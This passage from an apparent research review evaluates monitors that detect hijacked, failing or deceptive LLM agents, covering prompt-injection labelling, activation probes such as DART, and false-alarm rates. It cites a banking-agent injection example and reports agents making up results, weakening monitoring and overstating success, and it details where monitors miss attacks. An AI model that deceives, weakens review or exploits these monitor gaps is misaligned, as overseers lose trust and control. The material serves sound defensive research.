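Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold reduced unsafe runs by 94% but completed tasks by 82%. Warnings at the same threshold reduced unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by only 20%. An alarm with many false positives can still be useful if the response is mild.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard predicted every traffic violation and collision in seven scenarios. Its longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds and was less than a second in three of the seven scenarios.

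### Predicting failure from the pattern of actions

The states can also be the agent's actions themselves. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, sorted the steps in twelve public datasets into types, such as searching, editing and running a command. Their model has one state for each type, plus a starting state, and a transition wherever one type followed another in the recorded runs. (They drop most transitions that occurred only once.)

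The resulting *automata* have between 7 and 43 states. One with 25 states describes 2,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, even though 82% of those runs followed a unique path. The number of states is always the number of action types plus one, so the small size isn't evidence that agents have few modes. A loop of failed edits appears in this model as a repeated path between editing and reading the result, not as a single state.

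Whether a run fits the automaton is almost useless for predicting whether it will succeed, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Cho and colleagues therefore measured what happened in each state, such as the number of visits and errors, and how improbable the transitions were. A classifier trained on these measurements had an AUROC of 0.94 on telecom customer service and 0.80 on SWE-agent. These figures are for finished runs, and one of the strongest signs of success on SWE-agent was that the run ended with a submission, which a live monitor can't know in advance. In a separate test on SWE-agent, the AUROC was 0.66 after a quarter of the run, 0.73 after half and 0.77 at the end.

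Cho and colleagues also simulated a live alarm based on how repetitive a run was and how many different states it had visited. On SWE-agent, it caught 95.5% of failures after an average of 32% of the run, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of all runs failed, and these figures imply that the alarm also went off in about 84% of the successful runs. Its F1 score was 0.904, lower than the 0.914 from flagging every run.

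Stricter rules did better. The table shows the results when the alarm used only the repetition measure. The share of successful runs flagged is again calculated from the reported precision and failure rate.

| Repetition threshold | Failing runs caught | Successful runs flagged | Average point of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85% | About 72% | 39% of the run |
| 0.842 | 65% | About 37% | 47% of the run |
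| 0.917 | 39% | About 10% | 63% of the run |
| 0.957 | 11% | None | 59% of the run |

This is direct evidence that repetition can reveal some failures before a run ends, but most failures go undetected if false alarms have to be rare. One reason is that many failures involve little repetition. Cho and colleagues found that SWE-agent got stuck in long runs of about 99 steps in 44% of its failures, and usually submitted a wrong answer after about 29 steps in the other 56%. Repetition can also be a sign of success. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs returned to earlier states more often than failed ones.

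They also classified 97% of SWE-agent's failures as sudden, but this is weak evidence for abrupt regime shifts. They counted a failure as gradual if the run fitted the automaton less and less well. Since nearly every run fits almost perfectly from start to finish, this test could hardly have detected a gradual failure.

Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, used action patterns to correct an agent as it worked. The method labels each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. Of the 42 runs that contained the sequence plan–explore–plan, 83.3% succeeded, compared with 92.5% of all 347 runs. A program checked for risky patterns and added corrective instructions to the agent's prompt. The success rate was 6.2 percentage points higher in 246 runs with the program than in 101 without it. This evidence is weak because the two groups of runs came from different periods and were not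 randomly assigned. The groups also add up to 347, so Deng appears to have tested the program on the same runs used to find the patterns.

### Labelling the hijacked part of a run

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) comes closest to how biologists segment animal behavior. Its model labels each step of a run as benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. The injection point is the step at which an attacker's instruction arrives in a tool result. A failed injection is an instruction that the agent read but did not follow.

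In one run from the dataset, a banking agent looks up the fees on a loan, and the result includes an instruction to send the customer's details to an outside address for "verification". In the next step, the agent adds that address as a beneficiary. The lookup is the injection point, and the step after it is hijacked.

DriftNet is a neural network with under two million trained parameters. Its inputs at each step are a numerical summary of the step's text and whether the agent's action involved an address or website outside the user's known contacts and domains. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained it on labelled runs and tested it on 1,722 other runs with different task templates.

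| Type of run | Number of runs | Flagged as hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the attacker until the end | 450 | 99.8% |
| Agent follows the attacker for one or two steps, then recovers | 208 | 98.6% |
| Agent follows the attacker only after several more steps | 117 | 93.2% |
| Agent resists the attack | 218 | 0% |
| Harmless content that resembles an attack | 204 | 2.9% |
| Ordinary run | 525 | 1.5% |

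The model also identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked runs. The average overlap between the predicted and true hijacked steps (the number of steps in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.979. A simple classifier based on keywords and outside addresses caught 90% of the lasting hijacks but only 11% of the temporary ones, so reading the steps in order helps detect brief shifts.

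These results are for finished logs, in which the network can use later steps to label earlier ones, as smoothing does. Labeling steps live would be harder, because only the agent's actions after a malicious instruction arrives show whether the right label is "injection point" or "failed injection". Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest rerunning the model after each new step, but they haven't tested this, so its detection delay is unknown.

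The data may also make the task easier than it would be in practice. A single language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote all the runs, which are only 3 to 11 steps long. Each takes place in a fictional setting with a named user and company, and some settings appear mostly in attacked runs. The setting alone is enough to classify 86.9% of test runs correctly, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the more common answer. This shortcut can't explain how the model finds the right steps within a run, but it may have inflated the detection rates.

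### Observed and hidden states

Except for DriftNet, the monitors in this section read the current state directly from the record, so they don't need the forward filter, and a person can easily check why an alarm went off. But a state such as Exposed describes the agent's situation, not its way of working. An agent may move from Clear to Exposed without a regime change, for example because the user asked for a report on customer complaints.

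The three-state monitor can also miss a change in the agent's behavior. Suppose an attacker takes over an Exposed agent and raises its chance of leaking data at each step from 10% to 60%. The chance of a leak within five steps is now 99%, but the monitor still reports 41% because its estimate is based on average behavior in past runs. And if the attacker tells the agent to delete the user's backups, the agent can do so without leaving the Clear state. Such a monitor predicts danger along paths its designer already knows about and can't discover a new mode of behavior.

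One improvement is to account for the action the agent is about to perform. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) makes the next state depend on both the current state and the proposed action, so the model can assign a higher risk to an Exposed agent about to send an email than to one about to read another file. *DreamGuard* (2026) replaces the named states with a hidden numerical state that a neural network learns from past runs, and estimates the danger of each action before the agent carries it out. This hidden state can capture patterns that no one defined in advance, but it is harder to interpret.

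A switching model could keep the named states and add a hidden mode, with one transition table for normal work and another for hijacked work. Cho and colleagues fitted ordinary HMMs to agents' actions as a baseline. They considered the hidden states hard to interpret and based their alarm on the observed states, so their study doesn't show how well an HMM would work as an alarm.

The available statistics also don't show that a hidden mode would be useless. *Taxi* (2026) sorted the steps of four agents into 29 behaviors. Knowing the current behavior reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, and knowing the one before reduced it by at most another 0.02. Such a small reduction is compatible with lasting modes, because a single extra action reveals very little about the mode. In the earlier example of an agent that switches between Normal and Looping, knowing the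 outcome before last reduces the uncertainty about the next by only 0.013 bits. The forward filter works in that example because it combines evidence from many steps.

Models simpler than hidden Markov models may be enough. In *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (1999), Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter compared both kinds on the requests that programs make to an operating system and concluded that the simpler ones were probably sufficient for detecting intrusions.

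## Monitors that read an agent's internal activations

The monitors described so far use an agent's text, tool calls and errors. Anyone who runs the model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The activations at one layer after one token form a list called the *hidden state*, which depends on everything the model has read so far. In Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, this list has 4,096 numbers.

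A *direction* is a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the *projection*, which measures how far the hidden state lies along that direction. For a hidden state with two numbers, (3, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If a new message moves the hidden state to (5, 3), the projection rises to 5.4. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on hidden states, and the simplest kind compares the projection along one direction with a threshold.

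### Adding up changes in the hidden state

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, used a direction to build a live alarm called DART, which they published in late September 2026. It targets attacks that are spread over several messages or tool results, each of which looks acceptable alone. For example, an attacker might first have an agent collect some emails and only later have it forward them. DART works as follows:

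1. It records the hidden state *h*₀ after the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the agent.
2. Each time new context arrives, such as a user's message or a tool result, it records the hidden state again and computes the change, *δ*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ₊₁ − *h*ᵢ. Whatever the agent wrote since the previous piece of context counts as part of the new piece.
3. It projects the change onto a safety direction *u*, giving *r*ᵢ = *δ*ᵢ · *u*.
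4. It adds the projections to get a running sum, *A*ₜ = *r*₀ + … + *r*ₜ.
5. If *A*ₜ exceeds a threshold, it intervenes before the agent's next action. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores of benign calibration runs, which aims at a 10% false-alarm rate.

The sum *telescopes*, meaning that the intermediate terms cancel. After three pieces of context, the total change is (*h*₁ − *h*₀) + (*h*₂ − *h*₁) + (*h*₃ − *h*₂) = *h*₃ − *h*₀. In general,

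*A*ₜ = (*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*₀) · *u*

so the sum is the total displacement along the safety direction since the start of the run. Two runs that begin with the same system prompt and reach the same hidden state get the same sum, whatever happened in between. Unlike a CUSUM, the sum therefore has no memory of its own. DART relies on the model's hidden state to carry the effect of earlier steps. The separate terms are still useful because the largest *r*ᵢ indicates which piece of context moved the agent most.

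Unlike the switching models of reasoning activations, DART also doesn't infer discrete states, so it doesn't estimate which mode the agent is in or how long that mode usually lasts. A high sum means the hidden state has moved a long way in one direction, which could have happened in one jump or in ten small steps.

### Why ordinary drift hides an attack

The obvious way to compute a safety direction is to subtract the average activation change in benign runs from the average change in harmful runs. This direction can separate individual pieces of context fairly well, but a monitor that sums the projections over a run can still fail because benign changes don't necessarily project to zero.

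Wang and colleagues found this problem on ASEval, a benchmark that inserts harmful instructions into otherwise ordinary runs. Runs average 6.7 pieces of context, 1.8 of them harmful. In a diagnostic test with Qwen3-8B, each benign piece changed the sum by −6 on average. If three benign pieces arrive and then a harmful one adds 10, the sum goes −6, −12, −18, −8. It peaks at the first piece, before the attack, and a benign run has the same peak, so no threshold on the peak can separate the two. The sum peaked at the first piece in all 40 attacked runs in the diagnostic test.

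This is the problem that Page's floor at zero solves for CUSUM. With a floor, the same sum would go 0, 0, 0, 10, although it would no longer telescope. Wang and colleagues instead changed the direction. If *w* is the original direction and *m* is the average benign change, scaled to length 1, they replaced *w* with

*w* − (*w* · *m*) *m*

which is perpendicular to *m*. The average benign change then contributes nothing to the sum.

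Individual benign runs still deviate from the average, and over many steps these deviations can also trigger an alarm. The researchers therefore also removed the main directions in which benign changes vary. The table shows the effect for Qwen3-8B on ASEval.

| Removed from the safety direction | AUROC | Attacked runs caught | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 33% | 0% |
| Benign mean | 0.75 | 45% | 20% |
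| Benign mean and one main variation | 0.91 | 72% | 0% |
| Benign mean and 15 main variations | 0.96 | 78% | 0% |

The removed directions mostly encode ordinary features of a task. The benign mean tracks how far the run has progressed, the largest variations separate tool results from user messages, and smaller ones distinguish between tools. Removing these directions, like giving a GLM-HMM the task phase as an input, keeps a normal change of activity from looking like a change in the agent.

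### Results on six models

Wang and colleagues tested DART on six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Besides ASEval, they used MT-AgentRisk, in which a user splits a harmful task into messages that each look acceptable. Each test used 40 harmful and 40 benign runs.

| Model | ASEval: AUROC before and after removal | ASEval: attacks caught | MT-AgentRisk: attacks caught | MT-AgentRisk: benign runs flagged |
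|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 → 0.96 | 78% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 → 0.90 | 75% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 → 0.98 | 75% | 100% | 5% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.71 → 0.94 | 60% | 100% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.57 → 0.95 | 85% | 100% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 → 0.94 | 78% | 100% | 17% |

DART raised no false alarms on ASEval, but each model had only 40 benign runs, so the true rate for any one model could still be as high as 9%. On MT-AgentRisk, its false-alarm rate averaged 12% across models, close to the 10% target, though Mistral's rate was almost three times the target.

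The perfect detection on MT-AgentRisk is weak evidence that the monitor can detect regime shifts. Every message in a harmful conversation advances the attack, so these runs have no healthy period before the attack begins. Even the original direction had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on this benchmark. ASEval is the more relevant test because its attacks begin partway through a run.

With the improved direction, 84% to 87% of the alarms in attacked ASEval runs came at or after the first harmful instruction. The rest came before it and were false alarms. A catch rate of 78% would therefore mean that only about two-thirds of attacks triggered an alarm after they began. For five of the six models, the largest single change fell on a harmful piece of context 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 22% to 30% by chance.

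DART adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds to each monitored step. A full step of a Qwen3-8B agent took 3.9 seconds on the same machine, and a simplified version of a competing method, which uses another model to simulate the agent's possible next actions, added 6.7 seconds.

### A reminder instead of a stop

When the alarm goes off, DART leaves the agent running and adds a reminder. The reminder quotes the piece of context with the largest *r*ᵢ, warns that the requests are building toward an unsafe outcome, and tells the agent to refuse that step and the wider task.

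On MT-AgentRisk, the reminder cut the average attack success rate from 84% to 25%. ToolShield, which gives the agent fixed safety guidance throughout every run, cut it to 55%. On ASEval, DART cut the attack success rate from 97% to 52%. The share of benign runs that the agent completed without refusing fell from 93% to 85% on MT-AgentRisk and stayed at 97% on ASEval.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent's final response isn't a refusal, so an agent that sent the emails and then refused the next request would count as protected. Since the reminder tells the agent to say it can't help, the measure partly shows whether the agent follows the reminder.

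The reminder often fails to stop attacks that DART detects. DART caught every attack on MT-AgentRisk, but about half still succeeded against Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, while none succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-24B. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with a single planted instruction per run, the reminder raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks from 33% to 87% with Qwen3-8B and from 7% to 38% with Llama-3.1-8B. The reminder quotes the attacker's words, and Wang and colleagues concluded that these small models treat the quotation as a new instruction. With Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the reminder stopped every attack in the same test.

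### A signal that grows during the run

An agent can also turn to harmful behavior without an attacker. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (October 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B agents tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. Some agents reported the problem, and others made up a result. For each run, the researchers identified the decisive step, the first at which the agent's behavior revealed the outcome, and gave their detector only the hidden states from before it. They tested the detector on 250 honest and 250 deceptive runs.

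The detector averages the hidden states over several steps and compares the result with averages from known honest and deceptive runs. Its AUROC was 89.4% when it used all the steps before the decisive one. A detector that left out the last seven of these steps did about as well, at 90.4%. But a live monitor can't count back from a decisive step that hasn't happened yet. When steps were counted forward from the start, the average AUROC was 51.2% after one step, barely better than guessing, and 80.0% after ten.

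As with Song and Cai's averages, this rise doesn't show that any individual agent changed gradually. Suppose each deceptive agent's hidden state jumps at some step, and the detector ranks every agent that has jumped above every honest one but ranks the rest no better than chance. If a share *f* of the deceptive agents has jumped, the AUROC is *f* + (1 − *f*)/2. Sudden jumps in 2% of deceptive agents by the first step and 60% by the tenth would therefore produce almost exactly the reported figures.

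The averaging also makes a sudden jump look gradual. If an agent's hidden state jumps at step 6 and stays there, the average has moved by one-sixth of the jump at step 6 and by half of it at step 10. Runs that reached the decisive step early are also missing from the ten-step figure, so the two figures may describe different sets of runs. To tell jumps from drift, researchers would have to score each step separately and plot individual runs, or compare a switching model with a model of gradual change, as Ashwood and colleagues did for mice.

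A method designed for sudden jumps can still detect a gradual change, but more slowly. Suppose a detector's score averages 0 for honest agents and 1 for deceptive ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring random variation, a CUSUM designed for this change, with a threshold of 6.9, detects a sudden jump after about 14 steps. If the average instead climbs steadily over ten steps, detection takes about 21 steps, because the CUSUM gains no evidence during the first half of the climb. A two-state forward filter has a similar problem, since it can only describe an agent halfway through the change as probably honest or probably deceptive.

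The study also tested an intervention called *steering*. When the detector flagged a run, the researchers added the average difference between honest and deceptive hidden states to the model's activations as the run continued. The detector flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive runs (86%) and 48 of the 250 honest ones (19%). Steering made 121 of the 216 flagged deceptive runs honest, which suggests that this difference influences the agent's behavior and doesn't merely correlate with it. But steering also made 13 of the 48 wrongly flagged honest runs deceptive.

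### Exposure and commitment

A probe can score well without detecting anything about the agent's decision, because reading an attacker's instruction changes the agent's hidden state whether or not it goes on to obey. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, distinguishes *exposure*, the presence of the attacker's text in the agent's context, from *commitment*, the agent's own unsafe action afterward. Of the two, only commitment would be a change in the agent's behavior.

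Sinha tested Qwen2.5-7B on 280 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated office tasks and similar work. The agent made an unsafe tool call in 141 cases and read the attack but did not follow it in 99. The other 40 cases had no attack. A probe trained to separate the unsafe cases from all the others raised an alarm before the tool call in all 141 unsafe cases. It also raised alarms in all 99 cases where the agent resisted the attack and in 18 of the 40 clean ones. Its scores separated attacked cases from clean ones perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting which attacked agents would act unsafely was only 0.67.

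Sinha cites a similar failure in a 2026 study by Fomin, David and LeVi. A direction in the model's activations separated constructed examples perfectly, but it fired in none of 143 contexts they audited and none of 342 further test cases in which the model went on to act unsafely. Their best probe for future behavior had an AUROC of 0.80.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined an agent that browses websites using screenshots. Their probe separated screens with a malicious banner from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner's words with gibberish, the AUROC for telling the two banners apart was 0.489, no better than guessing. The test had only 20 runs, but it suggests that the probe detected the presence of a banner full of text rather than what the text said.

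Sinha suggests that the researchers who reported negative results may have trained their probes on the wrong comparison. When Sinha retrained the same kind of probe only on attacked cases, comparing unsafe agents with those that resisted, its AUROC for commitment rose from 0.67 to 0.76. A stronger type of probe reached 0.85, up to two steps before the unsafe call, and probes of two other models reached 0.90 and 0.91. The activations therefore contain some signal about the agent's later action. However, Sinha did not rerun the data of Fomin, David and LeVi, so the choice of comparison is only a possible explanation of their results.

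A simple classifier trained on the words in the agent's context did about as well as the best probe (0.855 versus 0.853), so the signal was also not specific to the activations. When Sinha split the data so that no user task appeared in both the training and test sets, the classifier scored 0.78 and the probe 0.80.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result on AgentDojo. Gao recorded activations just after an agent read an attack and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Each case had ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. With thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, the main activation monitor caught 53% of the cases with an unsafe attempt and had a 19% false-alarm rate. A monitor that used only the visible record caught 58%, with a 20% false-alarm rate. Another activation monitor had an AUROC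 of 0.92 across individual attempts but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

This objection applies to DART. On ASEval, the harmful runs contain an attack and the benign runs don't, and 97% of the attacks succeed when there is no defense. With so few runs in which the agent reads an attack and resists it, the results can't show whether DART detects the attack or the agent's response to it. An alarm for exposure to attacks can still be useful if it triggers a reminder, but it would go off often for an agent that regularly reads suspicious web pages and ignores what they say.

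This objection applies less to the deception study, because its honest and deceptive agents faced the same kinds of obstacle. But its main experiments don't include a classifier trained on the visible text, so they don't rule out that the signal was also present in what the agents wrote.

### Internal access compared with telemetry

A model computes its activations from the text, so in principle they contain no information that the complete text lacks. Gao states this as a formal result. Activations are useful in practice because the model has already done much of the interpretation, and a simple probe can use the result. They can also help when the monitor can't see all the text, such as when a system hides the model's reasoning.

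*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) demonstrated this advantage with pairs of runs that had identical messages and actions. The runs differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which in one run lacked information, making the call unsafe. Three *guard models*, which label content as safe or unsafe, did no better than guessing which run was unsafe. A direction in the same models' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. When the same edit was made to a tool the agent never called, the direction did little better than chance, as it should, because that edit didn't make the run unsafe. The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were almost perpendicular, so a monitor that tracks only one could miss the other kind of harm.

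*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared activations with telemetry as a basis for stopping runs that were likely to fail, with thresholds intended to let 95% of successful runs continue. On a simulated shopping task with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, stopping runs early saved 41.6% of the tokens when based on activations and 9.9% when based on telemetry. On a crafting game with Qwen2.5-7B, the savings were 42.2% and 24.8%. Adding telemetry to the activations didn't help.

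The telemetry in this test was only five simple measurements, such as the number of tokens and earlier error messages. The comparison therefore shows that activations outperformed a few crude signals, whereas Sinha and Gao found little or no advantage over a monitor that used the text. The signal often appeared before any shift could have taken place. In the crafting game, the AUROC for predicting failure was already 0.86 after the first round, when the agent had hardly had time to settle into one mode and leave it. The activations may partly have reflected that the task was too hard for the model.

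All these methods require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an online interface usually don't provide. Dubey accepts that activations beat telemetry when an operator has the model's weights, but says that for everyone else the choice is "telemetry versus nothing". Even with the weights, an operator needs software that can export hidden states during a run. Ruan and colleagues note that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can do this, but it writes the activations to shared storage and requires the operator to turn off a feature that processes long inputs in pieces. A probe also works only for the model it was trained on, so DART needs a new direction for each model.

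When a monitor can't access an agent's activations, a second model's activations can partly replace them. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained an attack. Across eight models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on new tasks and attacks. They then had Qwen3-8B read the records of other models' runs and applied Qwen3-8B's probe to its own hidden states. This probe did about as well as each model's own probe.

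An operator could use this method with a closed model, but it has only been shown to detect exposure, which is a property of the text that both models read. The second model sees only the visible record, which limits how well its hidden states could help predict what the agent will do next. Some of the models that Dong and colleagues tested still followed attacks that were clearly detectable in their own hidden states.

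## Accuracy when failures are rare, deployments change or attackers adapt

Suppose an operator has 100,000 agent runs a day and 100 of them go wrong. A detector that catches 90% of bad runs and raises false alarms on 5% of healthy ones will flag 90 bad runs and 4,995 healthy ones, so under 2% of its alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the detector would flag about 100 healthy runs, and about 47% of its alarms would be real.

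The share of alarms that are real is called *precision*. If a share *π* of all runs are bad,

precision = *π* × detection rate / [*π* × detection rate + (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate]

The table applies this formula to a detector that catches 90% of bad runs.

| Share of runs that are bad | Precision at 5% false alarms | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
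| 2% | 27% | 65% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8% | 47% |

Most published tests are closer to the top row than to the bottom one. In one test in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, 87% of the runs had failed. A detector set to flag 10% of healthy runs caught 63% of the failures, and 98% of its alarms were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 25% of its alarms would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. F1 scores also depend on how common bad runs are, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that a benchmark F1 score reveals little about how well a deployed monitor performs.

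Real failure rates are uncertain, but some evidence suggests that serious misbehavior is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% contained severe cases of an agent overstating its success. These figures come from judges built for the study, and if a judge had a 1% false-alarm rate, about half of the cases it flagged would be mistakes.

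OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced far fewer alerts. The trade publication SecurityBrief reports that the company checked tens of millions of runs in five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. That is at most one alert per 10,000 runs, whereas a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced at least 500,000 alerts. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this doesn't show how many cases both the monitor and the employees missed.

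A very low false-alarm rate is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a designer needs about 3,000 healthy runs without a false alarm. Dubey's check on the form of tool results flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, but at the same confidence level its true rate could still be as high as about 0.16%. Some detectors can't reach such a low rate at any threshold. If a judge grades runs from 1 to 10 and gives 0.5% of healthy runs a 10, every threshold that flags anything will flag at least 0.5% of healthy runs.

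### Detectors of hijacked agents under new conditions

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. In the test sets that contained both good and bad runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied this share, and six included no test on a second benchmark or data source.

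The researchers then ran the missing tests. They trained several detectors on AgentDrift, the synthetic dataset used for DriftNet, and set most thresholds to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that needs no training on examples. It prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions to check whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. All the detectors scored finished runs, so the study measures accuracy but not detection delay.

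| Detector | AUROC | Hijacked runs caught | Other runs flagged | Precision if 2% of runs are hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten measurements of behavior | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5% |
| The same, plus how often the agent used each tool | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% |
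| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5% |
| Classifier of the full text | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | At least 77% |

At a 2% attack rate, the detector in the second row would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Its precision also depends on how many healthy runs contain harmless material that resembles an attack. In this test, 27% did, and the detector flagged 39% of those runs but only 12% of the other healthy runs. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 12% if no healthy runs contained such material and 4% if all of them did.

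The text classifier's near-perfect score mostly reflects how the dataset was made. Each category of run has its own template, so the word "2026", for instance, appears in 74% of the ordinary training runs and only 5% of the attacked ones. A classifier can use such words to separate the two groups without learning anything about how a hijacked agent behaves.

**Unseen tools.** Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some tools during testing to simulate an operator adding new ones. When about half of the tool calls were hidden, the frequency of each tool's use no longer improved on the ten behavioral measurements. When all were hidden, the AUROC of the network that reads tool sequences fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%.

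The network had a special input for unknown tools, but the training data contained none, so the weights for that input were meaningless. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names in the training data with "unknown" largely solved the problem. With every tool name hidden, the retrained network had an AUROC of 0.794 and a false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

Thresholds can fail even when a detector has no untrained inputs. The researchers built their own version of DriftNet, which reads tool names as text, and tested it on task types they had left out of its training data. It still ranked runs well, with AUROCs of at least 0.90, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 11% on web tasks, and it caught only 35% of attacks on banking tasks.

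Finally, the researchers tested the detectors on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 runs without an attack, all recorded from commercial models.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Ten measurements of behavior | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| The same, plus tool use | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence of tools | 0.513 | 0.840 |
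| Version of DriftNet | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Full text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo. The last column shows that these detectors could have learned to separate the AgentDojo runs, so the failure comes mainly from the change of benchmark. The benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, labels and source of runs, and the study can't show which difference matters most.

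AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with either Llama or Claude. It isn't given tool results, so it can't simply detect the attacker's text and comes closer to detecting commitment, in Sinha's sense, than exposure. Of 4,987 runs in which the attack failed, AlignmentCheck flagged 21% with Llama and 6% with Claude, while the text classifier trained on AgentDojo flagged 31%.

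A monitor that ranked attacks well could still raise mostly false alarms. At a 2% attack rate, AlignmentCheck's precision on AgentDojo would be 10% with Llama and 32% with Claude (95% interval 20% to 59%). On AgentDrift, the same monitor's precision was only 5%. Meta, which released AlignmentCheck, had also evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, so the AgentDojo results may be somewhat optimistic.

### When the baseline goes out of date

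A monitor that learns only from healthy runs depends on healthy behavior staying the same. Dubey calibrated the CUSUM monitor on agents using Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to agents using Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks, tools and planted failures. The AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The Llama failures were therefore detectable, but Llama's normal behavior looked abnormal against the Qwen baseline.

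Some changes do less damage. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* raised the temperature of an agent whose activations it monitored. The AUROC was 0.793 with the old baseline and 0.814 with a new one. These figures don't show whether the old threshold still worked.

Operators often change an agent's model, prompt or tools, and each change may require a new baseline. Dubey's monitor is quick to refit, so the main burden is collecting healthy runs. If a designer sets the threshold at the highest score among *n* healthy runs, a new healthy run has about a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of exceeding it. An average false-alarm rate of 5% therefore requires 19 healthy runs, and a rate of 0.1% requires 999. An operator with 100,000 runs a day can collect 999 in about 15 minutes, but a team with 20 runs a day would need seven weeks, and the agent may change again before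 then.

Someone also has to know that the recent runs used to adjust a threshold are healthy. When Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on a new type of task, the detector that combined behavior and tool use flagged between 50% and 72% of healthy runs. They then adjusted the threshold on 200 unlabelled runs to bring the share of runs flagged back to its original level, which reduced the detector's average false-alarm rate to between 22% and 31%. But in a test with a 2% attack rate, the tool-sequence network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks after the same adjustment. Adjusting a threshold can limit the number of alarms, but it doesn't improve how the detector ranks runs.

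Calibrating a monitor on unchecked runs can also make it treat failures as normal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested this by mixing failed runs into a calibration set of 21 successful ones. When failures made up 30% of the set, the AUROC of a monitor that compared the text of whole runs fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The AUROC of a monitor that compared activations step by step barely changed, going from 0.842 to 0.849. In most of the failed runs, the agent worked normally and then gave up, so these runs added mainly normal steps to the second monitor's baseline. Failures that last for most of a run would probably reduce its accuracy more.

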